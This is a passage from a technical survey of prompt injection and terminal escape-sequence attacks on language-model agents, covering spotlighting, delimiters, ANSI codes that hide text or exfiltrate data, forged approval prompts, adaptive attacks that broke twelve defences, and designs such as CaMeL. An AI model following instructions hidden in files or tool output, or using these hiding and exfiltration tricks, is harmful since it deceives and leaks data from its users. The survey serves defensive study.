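Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the prompt can include the closing delimiter in the text. They recommended marking the text as a minimum. The marking character should not occur in normal text, so that a program can safely delete any copies before adding its own. If marks are placed only at spaces, a hostile text without spaces receives none, so it is better to insert them at random between tokens. They also suggested using a new random marker for each request, because they assumed that the attacker had read the whole prompt.

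Marking did not harm GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding did much more damage. GPT-4 could work with Base64 on most of the tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content. The team therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

The attack success rates of 0.0 and 1.8 per cent in the last row of the table come from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had trouble reading Base64. A model can't follow an instruction that it fails to decode, so part of the protection may have come from the same poor decoding that hurt its performance on other tasks. A model that decoded Base64 better would be more useful, but it would also recover more of the attacker's instructions.

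### Why encoding is not escaping

The fourth condition for escaping is that the text stays data when the receiver reads it. Escaping text for a terminal or database can meet this condition, but encoding text for a language model does not.

A language model has to decode Base64 text before it can summarise it, and decoding restores the meaning of any instruction in the text. The model may still act on that instruction, because no separate program finishes looking for commands before the decoding starts. Encoding makes the text's origin more obvious, but that helps only if the model uses the information. MITRE's chat server would have the same problem if it decoded its input before looking for commands.

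Some codes would even help an attacker. ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and applying it twice restores the original. An attacker who knows a program uses ROT13 can submit an instruction already in that code, and the program will turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues preferred Base64, which they called a one-way transformation. It is not strictly one-way, since anyone can decode it, but its output has no spaces, and finding a text that encodes to a readable sentence is much harder than with ROT13.

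Hines and colleagues compared prompts to early telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same wire as conversations. Engineers moved the tones to frequencies that voices did not use, which prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. The team thought that spotlighting, like the change of frequency, might separate the text from the instructions, but not securely. They saw no straightforward way to give existing language models a second channel.

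### Later tests of marking and delimiters

Microsoft (2025) described spotlighting as one of several layers of defence, alongside carefully written system prompts and tools that detect attacks. Microsoft also introduced it as a feature of Prompt Shields, its service for protecting AI applications.

The low attack rates of 2024 are a poor guide to how marking would perform today, because they came from variations on one simple attack against models that are now old. The attack also wasn't designed to get around the marks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, is a harder test. The section after next covers such attackers.

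Hines and colleagues intended their marks to show where text came from, but admitted that they did not clearly understand why the method worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's family of models, reports tests of a version that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that would otherwise trigger the attack. The model could still summarise the email reasonably well, but was less likely to recognise those phrases as instructions. This suggests that the marks protect partly by making the text harder to read, as Base64 did for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

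In October 2026, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested delimiters more broadly in *INFUSE*, using a benchmark of 40 tasks for AI agents, models that carry out work by running commands on a computer. They hid 56 attacks where an agent would come across them, such as in files, file names and program output. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average across 19 models.

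Nguyen and colleagues compared defences using five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents had been especially vulnerable. In the delimiter condition, they put markers around everything the agent read, labelling it as, for example, the content of a file. After each passage, they added a reminder not to follow instructions from untrusted data. In the instructional hardening condition, they put brackets around the user's request and left the untrusted text unmarked. They told the agent to follow only the bracketed request, and repeated this rule after every passage.

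| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Separate models that screen the text | about 44% |
| Rewriting the text to remove commands | 41.9% |
| Delimiters and a reminder | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% |

Delimiters combined with a reminder reduced the attack success rate for all five models, but roughly one attack in four still worked. The researchers never used the delimiters without the reminder, so it is unclear how much the delimiters contributed. The attacks came from prepared templates that were not designed to forge delimiters, so those that succeeded more likely did so by persuading the model than by imitating the delimiters.

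The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers did not run every defence on exactly the same tasks. Still, quoting the trusted request and repeating the rule worked better on average than quoting the untrusted text. Both reduced the share of tasks that some models completed. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, that share fell by 18.3 percentage points with delimiters and by 16.9 with instructional hardening. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it fell by 3.6 points with delimiters but rose by 8.6 with instructional hardening.

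## Terminals and language-model tools, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the INFUSE tests ran commands and read their output. Many programmers now use such agents from a terminal. An agent like Anthropic's Claude Code collects files, web pages and the output of other programs, passes them to a model, and prints much of that material in the terminal along with the model's replies. Many of the same bytes therefore reach both the model and the terminal, but only the terminal has a fixed control grammar.

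The terminal and the model respond to different parts of the text. A sequence that turns text white can hide a sentence on a white screen, but the model still receives the sentence. A sentence recommending a certain download doesn't affect the terminal, but the model may repeat the recommendation. An attacker can combine these effects by writing ordinary sentences that cause the model to output commands for the terminal, and using terminal commands to hide those sentences from the user.

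### Models that write escape sequences

In November 2024, Leon Derczynski reported in the post *LLM output can take over your computer* that language models can write working escape sequences. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, credits the discovery to Derczynski and the team behind Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. Mindgard tests for this by asking a model to repeat a string that contains the codes for blinking text and checking whether its output includes them.

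Mindgard also tests for the written-out form of ESC, a backslash followed by a few letters and digits. A terminal shows this form as ordinary text, but programs that handle JSON and similar formats routinely decode it. A program that decodes a model's reply before printing it turns the text back into a command, so a filter has to run after the decoding.

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, took up the finding a week later. His post *Terminal DiLLMa* describes a small Python program that sends a file to OpenAI's GPT-4o and prints the answer. When the user asked for a summary, instructions in the file led the model to include escape sequences in its answer, which made the terminal beep and show flashing, coloured text. In another demonstration, a web page made the model write a summary that moved the cursor and cleared the screen.

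Because the model supplies the ESC, a hostile file of this kind can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, and filtering the file would remove nothing. Rehberger sometimes needed several attempts, but found two ways to make the attack more reliable. Models can read control characters as well as write them, so the file can contain the codes and an instruction to repeat them. If the model can run programs, it can also run one that prints the codes.

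Some of the effects were more serious than flashing text:

- **Hidden text.** The reply contained words that the terminal did not show, or backspaces that removed words already on the screen.
- **Links.** The reply contained a clickable link whose address included data from the prompt, so a click would send that data to the attacker. The terminal in the code editor VS Code asked for confirmation before opening the link. Apple's Terminal does not support such links.
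- **Clipboard.** The reply placed text in the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals that Rehberger tried removed the final newline, so a pasted command would wait for the Enter key, but some kept it.
- **Network lookups.** Apple's Terminal looked up an internet name in response to an escape sequence. The lookup reaches whoever runs that part of the internet's naming system, so a name made from the user's data delivers the data without a click. Leadbeater had described this behaviour in 2023, and it still worked in December 2024.

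Rehberger wrote the vulnerable program for these demonstrations, so they show what a model's output can do to a terminal, but not how many real tools print that output unfiltered.

### Escaping the model's output

Rehberger proposes printing the model's reply in caret notation. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he provides functions for this in Python and Go, and recommends that tools escape model output by default and let users turn escaping off if they need to. The terminal processes a model's reply by the same rules as an untrusted file, so the fix works regardless of how the attacker got the model to produce the escape sequences.

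MITRE added advice about language models to its CWE-150 entry in April 2026, following a suggestion from Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA. MITRE suggests filtering the model's output and keeping escape codes out of its vocabulary. Developers would do the latter when they train the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. MITRE thinks this change is unlikely to make the model's answers worse, even when someone asks how to set colours in a terminal. But it rates the protection as limited, because a model might still assemble an escape code from several tokens.

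A model that can run programs has another way around the restriction, because a program can print an ESC even when the model has no token for it. A filter between the model's tool and the terminal catches the character wherever it came from. The filter would also work in MITRE's example, where an attacker has planted escape codes in the model's training data and the conversation contains no hostile file to check.

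### Text that the user cannot see

In *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (April 2025), the security company Trail of Bits examined text that passes from outside tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server provides a written description of each of its tools, which the model uses to decide which tool to use. Trail of Bits found that Claude Code version 0.2.76 did not filter escape sequences from tool descriptions or tool output.

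The main demonstration used a tool that supposedly supplied details of the user's computers. Most of its output was harmless, but it included a claim that the user's Windows machine had to download Python packages from a particular server. An escape sequence made that claim white, so the user saw a gap in the text. The model still read the claim and recommended the attacker's server when it answered a question.

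White text is visible on a dark screen, but Trail of Bits also described methods that work on any background. The tool's output can move the cursor back and write a false report of a security scan over the instructions. It can also clear the screen and then print blank lines, so the user thinks a long output has scrolled past. A hyperlink can display one address and open another.

Trail of Bits advised developers to replace every ESC byte with a placeholder, because "all escape sequences recognized by modern terminals start with that byte". This is not quite true, because some emulators also recognize sequences that start with character 155. A filter has to replace that character too, along with backspaces and carriage returns, which can help to overwrite text without an escape sequence.

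Such a filter would have made the sentence about the server visible on the screen, and an attentive user might have objected to it. Trail of Bits also recommended reading a tool's code and description in an editor before connecting it to an agent.

### Forged approval prompts

Because models sometimes follow instructions in the text they fetch, many agents ask the user for approval before they run a command or use a tool. The request often appears as text in the terminal and may include words supplied by the tool's author.

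OpenClaw, an open-source agent, copied tool titles into its approval prompts without removing escape sequences. A malicious title could therefore change what users saw when deciding whether to approve a tool, and what they later saw in the permission log. The flaw, CVE-2026-35651, belongs to MITRE's class CWE-150. It affected versions 2026.2.13 to 2026.3.24, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in 2026.3.25.

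The flaw has a medium severity score of 5.3 out of 10. The score is based on a small loss of integrity in OpenClaw and no effect on other systems, so it seems to exclude the effects of anything a deceived user then approves. Those effects may be the larger risk with an agent, because the approval prompt is there to catch cases where the model has been misled.

A similar flaw affected igniter, which installs packages for the programming language Elixir. Before it adds a package, igniter shows the package's owners and download count to help developers notice a malicious package with a familiar-looking name. EEF CNA, which assigns CVE numbers for Elixir-related software, reported in September 2026 that a package's description could overwrite these details with forged ones. Igniter removed newlines from the description but no other control characters. Version 0.8.4 fixed the flaw.

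Deleting the codes can cause a different problem in an approval prompt. MITRE cites a program that removed escape sequences from a file name in its permission dialog but kept them in the name it used to open the file. The user could approve one file and give access to another. Caret notation avoids this because names that differ only in their control characters still look different on screen.

Some agents run commands they classify as safe without asking the user, so they must interpret each command the way the shell does. According to a September 2026 entry in MITRE's class, the parser in OpenAI's coding agent Codex interpreted one piece of PowerShell syntax differently from PowerShell. If Codex followed instructions in a hostile project, it could write to a file without asking the user. OpenAI could correct the parser to match PowerShell, as the developers of `less` had done with hyperlinks.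 Codex would then ask for approval, but the model could still follow the project's instructions.

### Old flaws in new terminal features

An agent that prints everything it reads can also expose the terminal to files the user never chose to open. In 2024 and 2026, researchers found several terminal emulators in which displaying a hostile file was enough, or nearly enough, to run a command.

One of these flaws made H D Moore's 2003 title attack possible again. Leadbeater (2024) reported in *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug* that versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 of iTerm2, a macOS emulator, ignored the setting that turns title reporting off. An attacker could combine title reports with iTerm2's built-in tmux support, which was on by default, to inject commands. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38396* rates the severity of this combination at 9.8. Version 3.5.2 fixed the flaw.

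### A file that posed as a helper program

The iTerm2 flaw CVE-2026-41253 came from a feature for remote logins. Codex found it during a joint project between OpenAI and the security company Calif. Hung Nguyen explains in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (2026) that iTerm2 can send a small helper script, called the conductor, to the remote computer. The script can tell iTerm2 which shell is in use, upload files and run commands. It exchanges messages with iTerm2 as escape sequences in the same stream as the text on the screen, rather than over its own network connection.

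iTerm2 did not check that these messages came from a conductor it had started, so a text file could contain them. The attack worked as follows:

1. The user displays the file, which announces that a conductor is ready.
2. iTerm2 sends the conductor its usual questions, and forged replies later in the file answer them.
3. iTerm2 sends the conductor a command, encoded in Base64. Since no conductor is running, the shell on the user's own computer receives it as typed input.
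4. The shell rejects most of the Base64 as nonsense. But the attacker has chosen the details so that the last part is also the name of a program in the current folder, and the shell runs that program.

The attacker therefore had to supply the program as well as the text file, and the user had to display the file from the right folder. VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution* notes that this narrows the attack. These conditions are not very hard to meet, though, because a downloaded software project often contains both a readme file and programs.

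Calif reported the flaw on 30 March 2026, and iTerm2's source code contained a fix the next day. When Nguyen published the details on 17 April, no stable release included the fix. Calif had also reconstructed the attack from the fix alone, so others could have done the same while most users were still vulnerable. The first stable version with the fix, 3.6.10, came out on 20 April, according to VPN Central.

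NVD's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026) lists versions up to 3.6.9 as affected and gives the flaw the alias "hypothetical in-band signaling abuse". "In-band signaling" describes the cause well, but the abuse was no longer hypothetical, because Calif had published a working demonstration the day before.

### Echo-backs in Kitty and iTerm2

Kitty is a terminal emulator that has added many commands of its own, including some for displaying images. In 2026 its developers fixed at least three flaws that let displayed text reach the shell as typed input.

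Before version 0.47.0, one escape code made Kitty send back an error message without escaping it. The message included a line ending, so the shell ran the command it contained, according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-42850 Kitty has a shell command injection*. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-42850* gives the example of a victim who connects to an attacker's computer with netcat, a networking tool that displays whatever the other side sends. A colour query had a similar flaw until version 0.47.3. Kitty's reply repeated the attacker's text, including any newlines, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54057* (2026).

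The third flaw required two commands. Debian's *CVE-2026-72913* explains that one copied printable characters to the shell's input and the other made Kitty send a newline. The newline made the shell run those characters without the user pressing Enter. Kitty's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.48.2, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72913* gives it a preliminary severity of 7.8. A developer who tested each command separately could easily have missed the danger, because neither was a full echo-back on its own.

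Two other Kitty flaws did not involve the shell:

- Displayed text could make Kitty run an attacker's Python code inside its own process, without asking for approval. Version 0.47.0 fixed this, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-42851*.
- Kitty made an arithmetic error when it checked the position of part of an image. It used 32-bit numbers, which return to 0 after 4,294,967,295. A very large position could therefore produce a small result and pass the check, after which Kitty read or wrote memory outside the image. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33642* lists version 0.46.2 and earlier as affected, with a severity of 9.8.

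iTerm2 also supports Kitty's image commands, which it receives in application strings, one of ECMA's four kinds of control string. On 21 November 2026, ii4gsp (2026), in *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection*, described a flaw in how it did so.

An image command can name a file for the terminal to display. If iTerm2 could not open the file, it sent back an error message that included the file's path, with any newlines intact. The shell treated each newline as the end of a command. iTerm2 had a trust check for operating-system strings that could have prevented this, but did not apply it to application strings. The attack worked with the default settings in bash, Zsh and fish. Versions 3.6.1 to 3.7.8 were vulnerable, and version 3.7.9 fixed the flaw.

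Szabo found this same mistake in xterm in 2008, and developers can make it again whenever they add a query or error message.

Escaping untrusted text before displaying it prevents all these attacks, including the one with the arithmetic error, because the terminal never starts to read the command. But it does not protect against text that reaches the shell by another route. When a user dragged a file into the window of the emulator Tabby, Tabby typed the file's path at the prompt. Until version 1.0.233, it did not escape control characters in the path, so dragging in a file with a malicious name could run a command, according to a May 2026 entry in MITRE's class.

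### Programs that still print raw text

By October 2026, 156 CVE entries cited MITRE's class CWE-150. One of them, CVE-2026-81856, concerns Hex, the package manager for Elixir. From version 0.0.1 until 2.5.2, Hex printed package descriptions, search results and error messages with their control characters intact. Anyone could publish a package whose description changed the web address or suggested command on a developer's screen, or wrote to the clipboard. Hex now escapes these control characters before printing.

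The Hex entry also mentions bidirectional overrides, invisible Unicode characters that change the direction of text. Computers need them to display text that mixes languages such as Hebrew and English, but an attacker can use them to make the characters of a web address appear in a different order. They are not among the 65 control characters that terminals act on, so a filter meant to prevent deception has to list them separately.

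Other programs had some protection that did not work:

- Flysystem, a file-storage library for the language PHP, checked file names for control characters. The check reported an error if a name contained malformed UTF-8, and Flysystem treated the error as if the check had found nothing. A name with both malformed UTF-8 and an escape sequence therefore got through, according to MITRE.
- A comment in the source code of the file browser broot stated that some characters might have been removed from file names. No part of the program removed any.
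- A function in KDE, a desktop environment for Linux, was supposed to quote text safely for a shell. Some of that text went to the shell through a terminal, where a control character could take effect despite the quotation, as MITRE records.

Tools made for use with language models have the same kinds of flaw. Claude HUD, a status display for Claude Code, put folder and branch names into hyperlinks without removing control characters, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026). Its developer has since patched it, and the entry rates the severity at only 2.4. Until version 1.2.8, usage_rules, which collects advice for coding agents from the packages in a project, printed documentation from those packages without escaping it. EEF CNA notes that the tool changed the text only by adding escape sequences.

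### A package description with two readers

Developers and coding agents can both search for packages with Hex. Suppose a publisher uses a package's description to ask AI agents to choose that package over its competitors, and surrounds the request with escape sequences that hide it on a developer's screen.

| Version of Hex | What the developer sees | What the agent's model reads |
|---|---|---|
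| Before 2.5.2 | The description without the sentence | The description, the sentence and the codes |
| 2.5.2 or later | The description, the sentence and the codes in visible form | The description, the sentence and the codes in visible form |

Escaping stops the terminal from executing the codes, so the developer can see the sentence and avoid the package. But the model receives the same request with or without escaping, and may follow it either way.

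The codes may also affect the model, but not by any fixed rule. Dropbox's tests with backspaces showed that making the codes visible does not necessarily make them safer for the model.

A publisher who wants to influence only the agent can leave out the codes. Hex then has nothing to escape, and the request reaches the model as the publisher wrote it.

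## The 2025 argument that prompts cannot be escaped

In the December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against expecting a fix for prompt injection as reliable as the one for SQL injection. Security professionals who knew web applications well often assumed the two weaknesses worked alike. Someone who expects a complete fix may build a system that is unsafe without one.

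### From the database to the next token

The argument has four steps:

1. A database treats instructions and data differently. An instruction is something the database engine does, while data is something it stores or uses in a query.
2. The defences that work enforce this difference. Parameterised queries do so for databases, and some ARM processors protect memory in a similar way, by tagging it according to its purpose and enforcing the tags.
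3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It takes the whole prompt, whoever wrote each part, and predicts the next token.
4. Developers can filter out attacks, mark the data or train the model to give priority to their instructions. All three methods try to add a distinction that the model lacks, so they can make an attack less likely to succeed but cannot rule it out.

Applied to escaping, this means that no rewriting of a CV can guarantee that a model won't follow an instruction in it.

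David C concludes, more cautiously than the post's title, that it is "very possible" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. OpenAI took a similar view two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its web browser. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reported.

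### An inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights can trick into misusing its rights. The recruiter's tool from the earlier example could be one, because a candidate who can't approve themselves for interview may get the tool to do it by hiding a sentence in their CV.

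Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is carrying out before it uses its rights. A language model can't make that check reliably because the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden sentence reach it in the same text, which is why David C adds the word "inherently".

Developers should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and should limit the damage in advance. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C fears that prompt injection will otherwise repeat the history of SQL injection, which was first described in the 1990s but peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL.

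### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The argument supports the weaker claim that no list of forbidden phrases can be complete, because an attacker can always reword a request. This problem already came up under the first condition for escaping. Hostile text also does not have to contain an instruction, as the forged emails in Choi and colleagues' tests showed.

The third step of the argument doesn't establish the stronger claim that no model can ever keep instructions and data apart. "Next token" describes what a model produces and leaves open how the model computes it. A model could in principle predict its next token without ever following instructions from a marked stretch of text. Nothing in present models enforces such a rule, but that doesn't show that no model could learn it or have it built in.

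Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove something close to the stronger claim. A model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The word "you" gets the same embedding whether a developer or a stranger wrote it, so the embedding can't reveal the source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source is:

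```
error = 1/2 × (1 − D)
```

*D* measures how much the numbers for trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. When *D* is 0.9, even the best possible guess is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

For single words, *D* is certainly below 1. But a model also combines each token with the ones before it, including role markers, so the resulting numbers for a developer's "you" and a stranger's "you" might not overlap at all. Pant and colleagues assume that they do, which is the point in dispute.

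The paper also uses a narrow definition of security, which requires a model to make the same decision about a request however someone encodes it. A model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would meet this requirement. The proof doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which an outside program authorises each action. Within these limits, it shows only that training on a finite number of examples can't guarantee the right behaviour for every possible wording.

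Other researchers leave the question open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as a research problem, but adds "if attainable". Training might improve the separation, and reserved tokens might give the model a signal that outsiders can't forge. Later sections cover both approaches.

### How models infer who is speaking

Experiments have tested how well existing models separate the two, and the results support David C.'s view. The markers around a message affect which source a model attributes it to, but so do the message's content, style and position.

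Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained a version of GPT-3.5 to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. In the test, the developer told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to ignore that restriction, either in the user's message or in the developer's instructions. A model that distinguished between the roles would refuse in the first case and comply in the second. The trained model refused 99.8 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.2 per cent in the second. Before training, it refused 100 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively. The training apparently made the model disregard the sentence wherever it appeared.

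They then trained Llama 3, a small open model, on about 2,300 examples without any attacks. In each one, the developer set a task, and the user's text could be read either as material for the task or as a new request. The model learned to treat the text as material, but it did so by learning which kinds of task to obey, such as checking grammar, rather than by tracking whether text came from the developer or the user. When the researchers swapped the developer's text with the user's, the output hardly changed.

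Adding swapped examples to the training reduced this problem, but the model then followed whatever text was closest to the beginning of the prompt. In one test, it answered correctly every time until the researchers put a few general remarks before the developer's main instruction, which cut its accuracy to below 50%. Putting blank tokens in the same place, or changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, also weakened the instruction.

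Wang and colleagues think the role markers give too weak a signal, so the model relies on easier clues. To strengthen the signal, they left a gap in the position numbers between the developer's text and the user's. This raised Llama's resistance from 33 to 62 per cent against attempts to extract its instructions, but only from 33 to 37 per cent against attempts to take over its task.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed the same passages of ordinary web text between the markers for each role, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a language model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

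They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning, which some models write before they answer. The average probability that the classifier gave to this text being reasoning was 85 per cent with the correct markers, 83 per cent without any markers, and 85 per cent with markers that labelled the whole conversation as the user's. The style of the text had the same internal effect as the marker, and it outweighed a marker that contradicted it.

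The same happened with text written in the style of a user's message, which an attacker might hide in a web page. Ye and colleagues marked such text as the output of a tool. In tests on four models, the classifier still gave a 76 to 88 per cent probability that the text came from the user, and at most 20 per cent that it came from a tool.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to a stranger, the researchers varied the words around the same request, including plain claims about who had written it. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts when the model's internal numbers least resembled those for a user's message, and in 70 per cent when they resembled them most. A separate test used an attack that imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewriting it in a different style, with the same argument, cut its success rate from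 61 to 10 per cent.

Escaping text for these models is hard because they can mistake what a piece of text is based on how it sounds. A database doesn't treat a surname as SQL just because it sounds like SQL. However, Ye and colleagues applied their classifier only to models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and larger ones may keep roles apart better.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

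If models can't reliably tell who is speaking, a defence that looks strong against known attacks may fail against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this on twelve published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten of the twelve target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers for themselves.

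The team used four kinds of adaptive attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to find useful changes to the text. The second was a language model that learned from rewards for successful attacks. The third kept the most promising texts, varied them and tested them again. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the automated method that seemed most likely to beat it.

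| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or marking the prompt | Spotlighting, repeating the user's request | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
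| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. (The spotlighting that Nasr and colleagues describe uses delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against using alone.) On some of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

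Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's request as a routine step in the user's task. A filter can't block such texts without blocking many harmless ones, which supports the weaker claim about lists.

The results don't show how hard the attacks were to find. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a great deal of computing power, and in some tests the attackers could see how suspicious a filter rated each attempt. Someone who hides text in a web page usually gets much less information. The percentages come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the defences. Breaking these twelve defences doesn't prove that others will fail, and none of the twelve worked by restricting what a misled agent can do.

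*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more limited attacker, which saw only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the adapted attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from zero to only 4.6 per cent, so the danger depends a good deal on the model as well as the defence. PIGuard also blocked so much harmless text that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer of their ordinary tasks.

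Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would be above 99 per cent, so some situations evidently resisted attack far better than others.

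### Limiting what a misled model can do

David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model's judgement. One simple rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A model that reads email from strangers should not be able to do anything its owner wouldn't let a stranger do. David C still thinks marking untrusted text is worthwhile, and advises developers to log failed actions because an attacker will probably need several attempts.

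Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build such an agent:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results, but the agent can't use them either |
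| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads the untrusted text | Change a value that the plan uses |
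| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program | Change a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the first action, but not the later reply |

The recruiter's tool could use map-reduce. A separate model would read each CV and return only a score, so a sentence hidden in one CV couldn't change another candidate's score or cause an email to be sent. It could still get its author an undeserved high score, which is the main harm for this tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept such limitations in exchange for firm restrictions on an agent's actions, and doubt that a general-purpose agent can be made reliably safe with current models.

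### CaMeL and the parameterised query

The nearest thing to a parameterised query for an agent is CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and the university ETH Zurich. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed in 2023. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. One model, the planner, sees only this request and writes a short program:

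```
email   = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

CaMeL's interpreter, which is conventional software, then runs the program. In the second line, it passes the email to another model, the reader, which has no access to tools. The planner never receives the email or the address. The name `address` works like `$1` in the SQL example.

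An instruction in the email therefore can't add a step to the program. But it may cause the model reading the email to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the original dual LLM pattern had no defence against this. CaMeL's interpreter records where each value came from. Since `address` came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted and checks it against a security policy before the third line runs. The policy might allow the agent to send to known addresses and require the user's approval for any other.

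CaMeL gives control over the tools to an interpreter with a fixed grammar, which applies the same rules every time, but the language model is still as easy to confuse as before. The protection is less complete than in a database, which can store a surname without processing its meaning. The model that reads an email has to process its meaning, so a malicious email can still cause it to write a false summary, for example.

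The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks for agents in settings such as banking, travel and office work. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL and OpenAI's o3 model completed 77 per cent of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The attacks that CaMeL is designed to prevent all failed. The CaMeL agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

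Those attacks were fixed in advance, as were the ones that had made earlier defences look strong. *AutoDojo* provides a harder test. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced ordinary performance the most on four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against CaMeL's interpreter, which checks where a value came from and ignores its wording, but this protection works only if the policies are written correctly.

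CaMeL's developers admit that writing security policies is a burden. Users have to specify and maintain the policies, and people who are asked for approval too often learn to approve everything. Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence of its kind, was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### When agents pass text to one another

Data that CaMeL has kept harmless can become dangerous again when several agents work together, just as an escaped surname can when a program reuses it in a second query. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL. A user asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. One agent read the applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages.

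The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents correctly handled it as data. Then the coordinator's program pasted the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it. Every agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the third agent's planner treated the whole sentence as its user's request and added a step that emailed the details to the outsider.

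The remedy resembles the parameterised query even more closely. In an extended version of CaMeL, one agent sends another a written instruction and, separately, a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving planner gets only the values' names.

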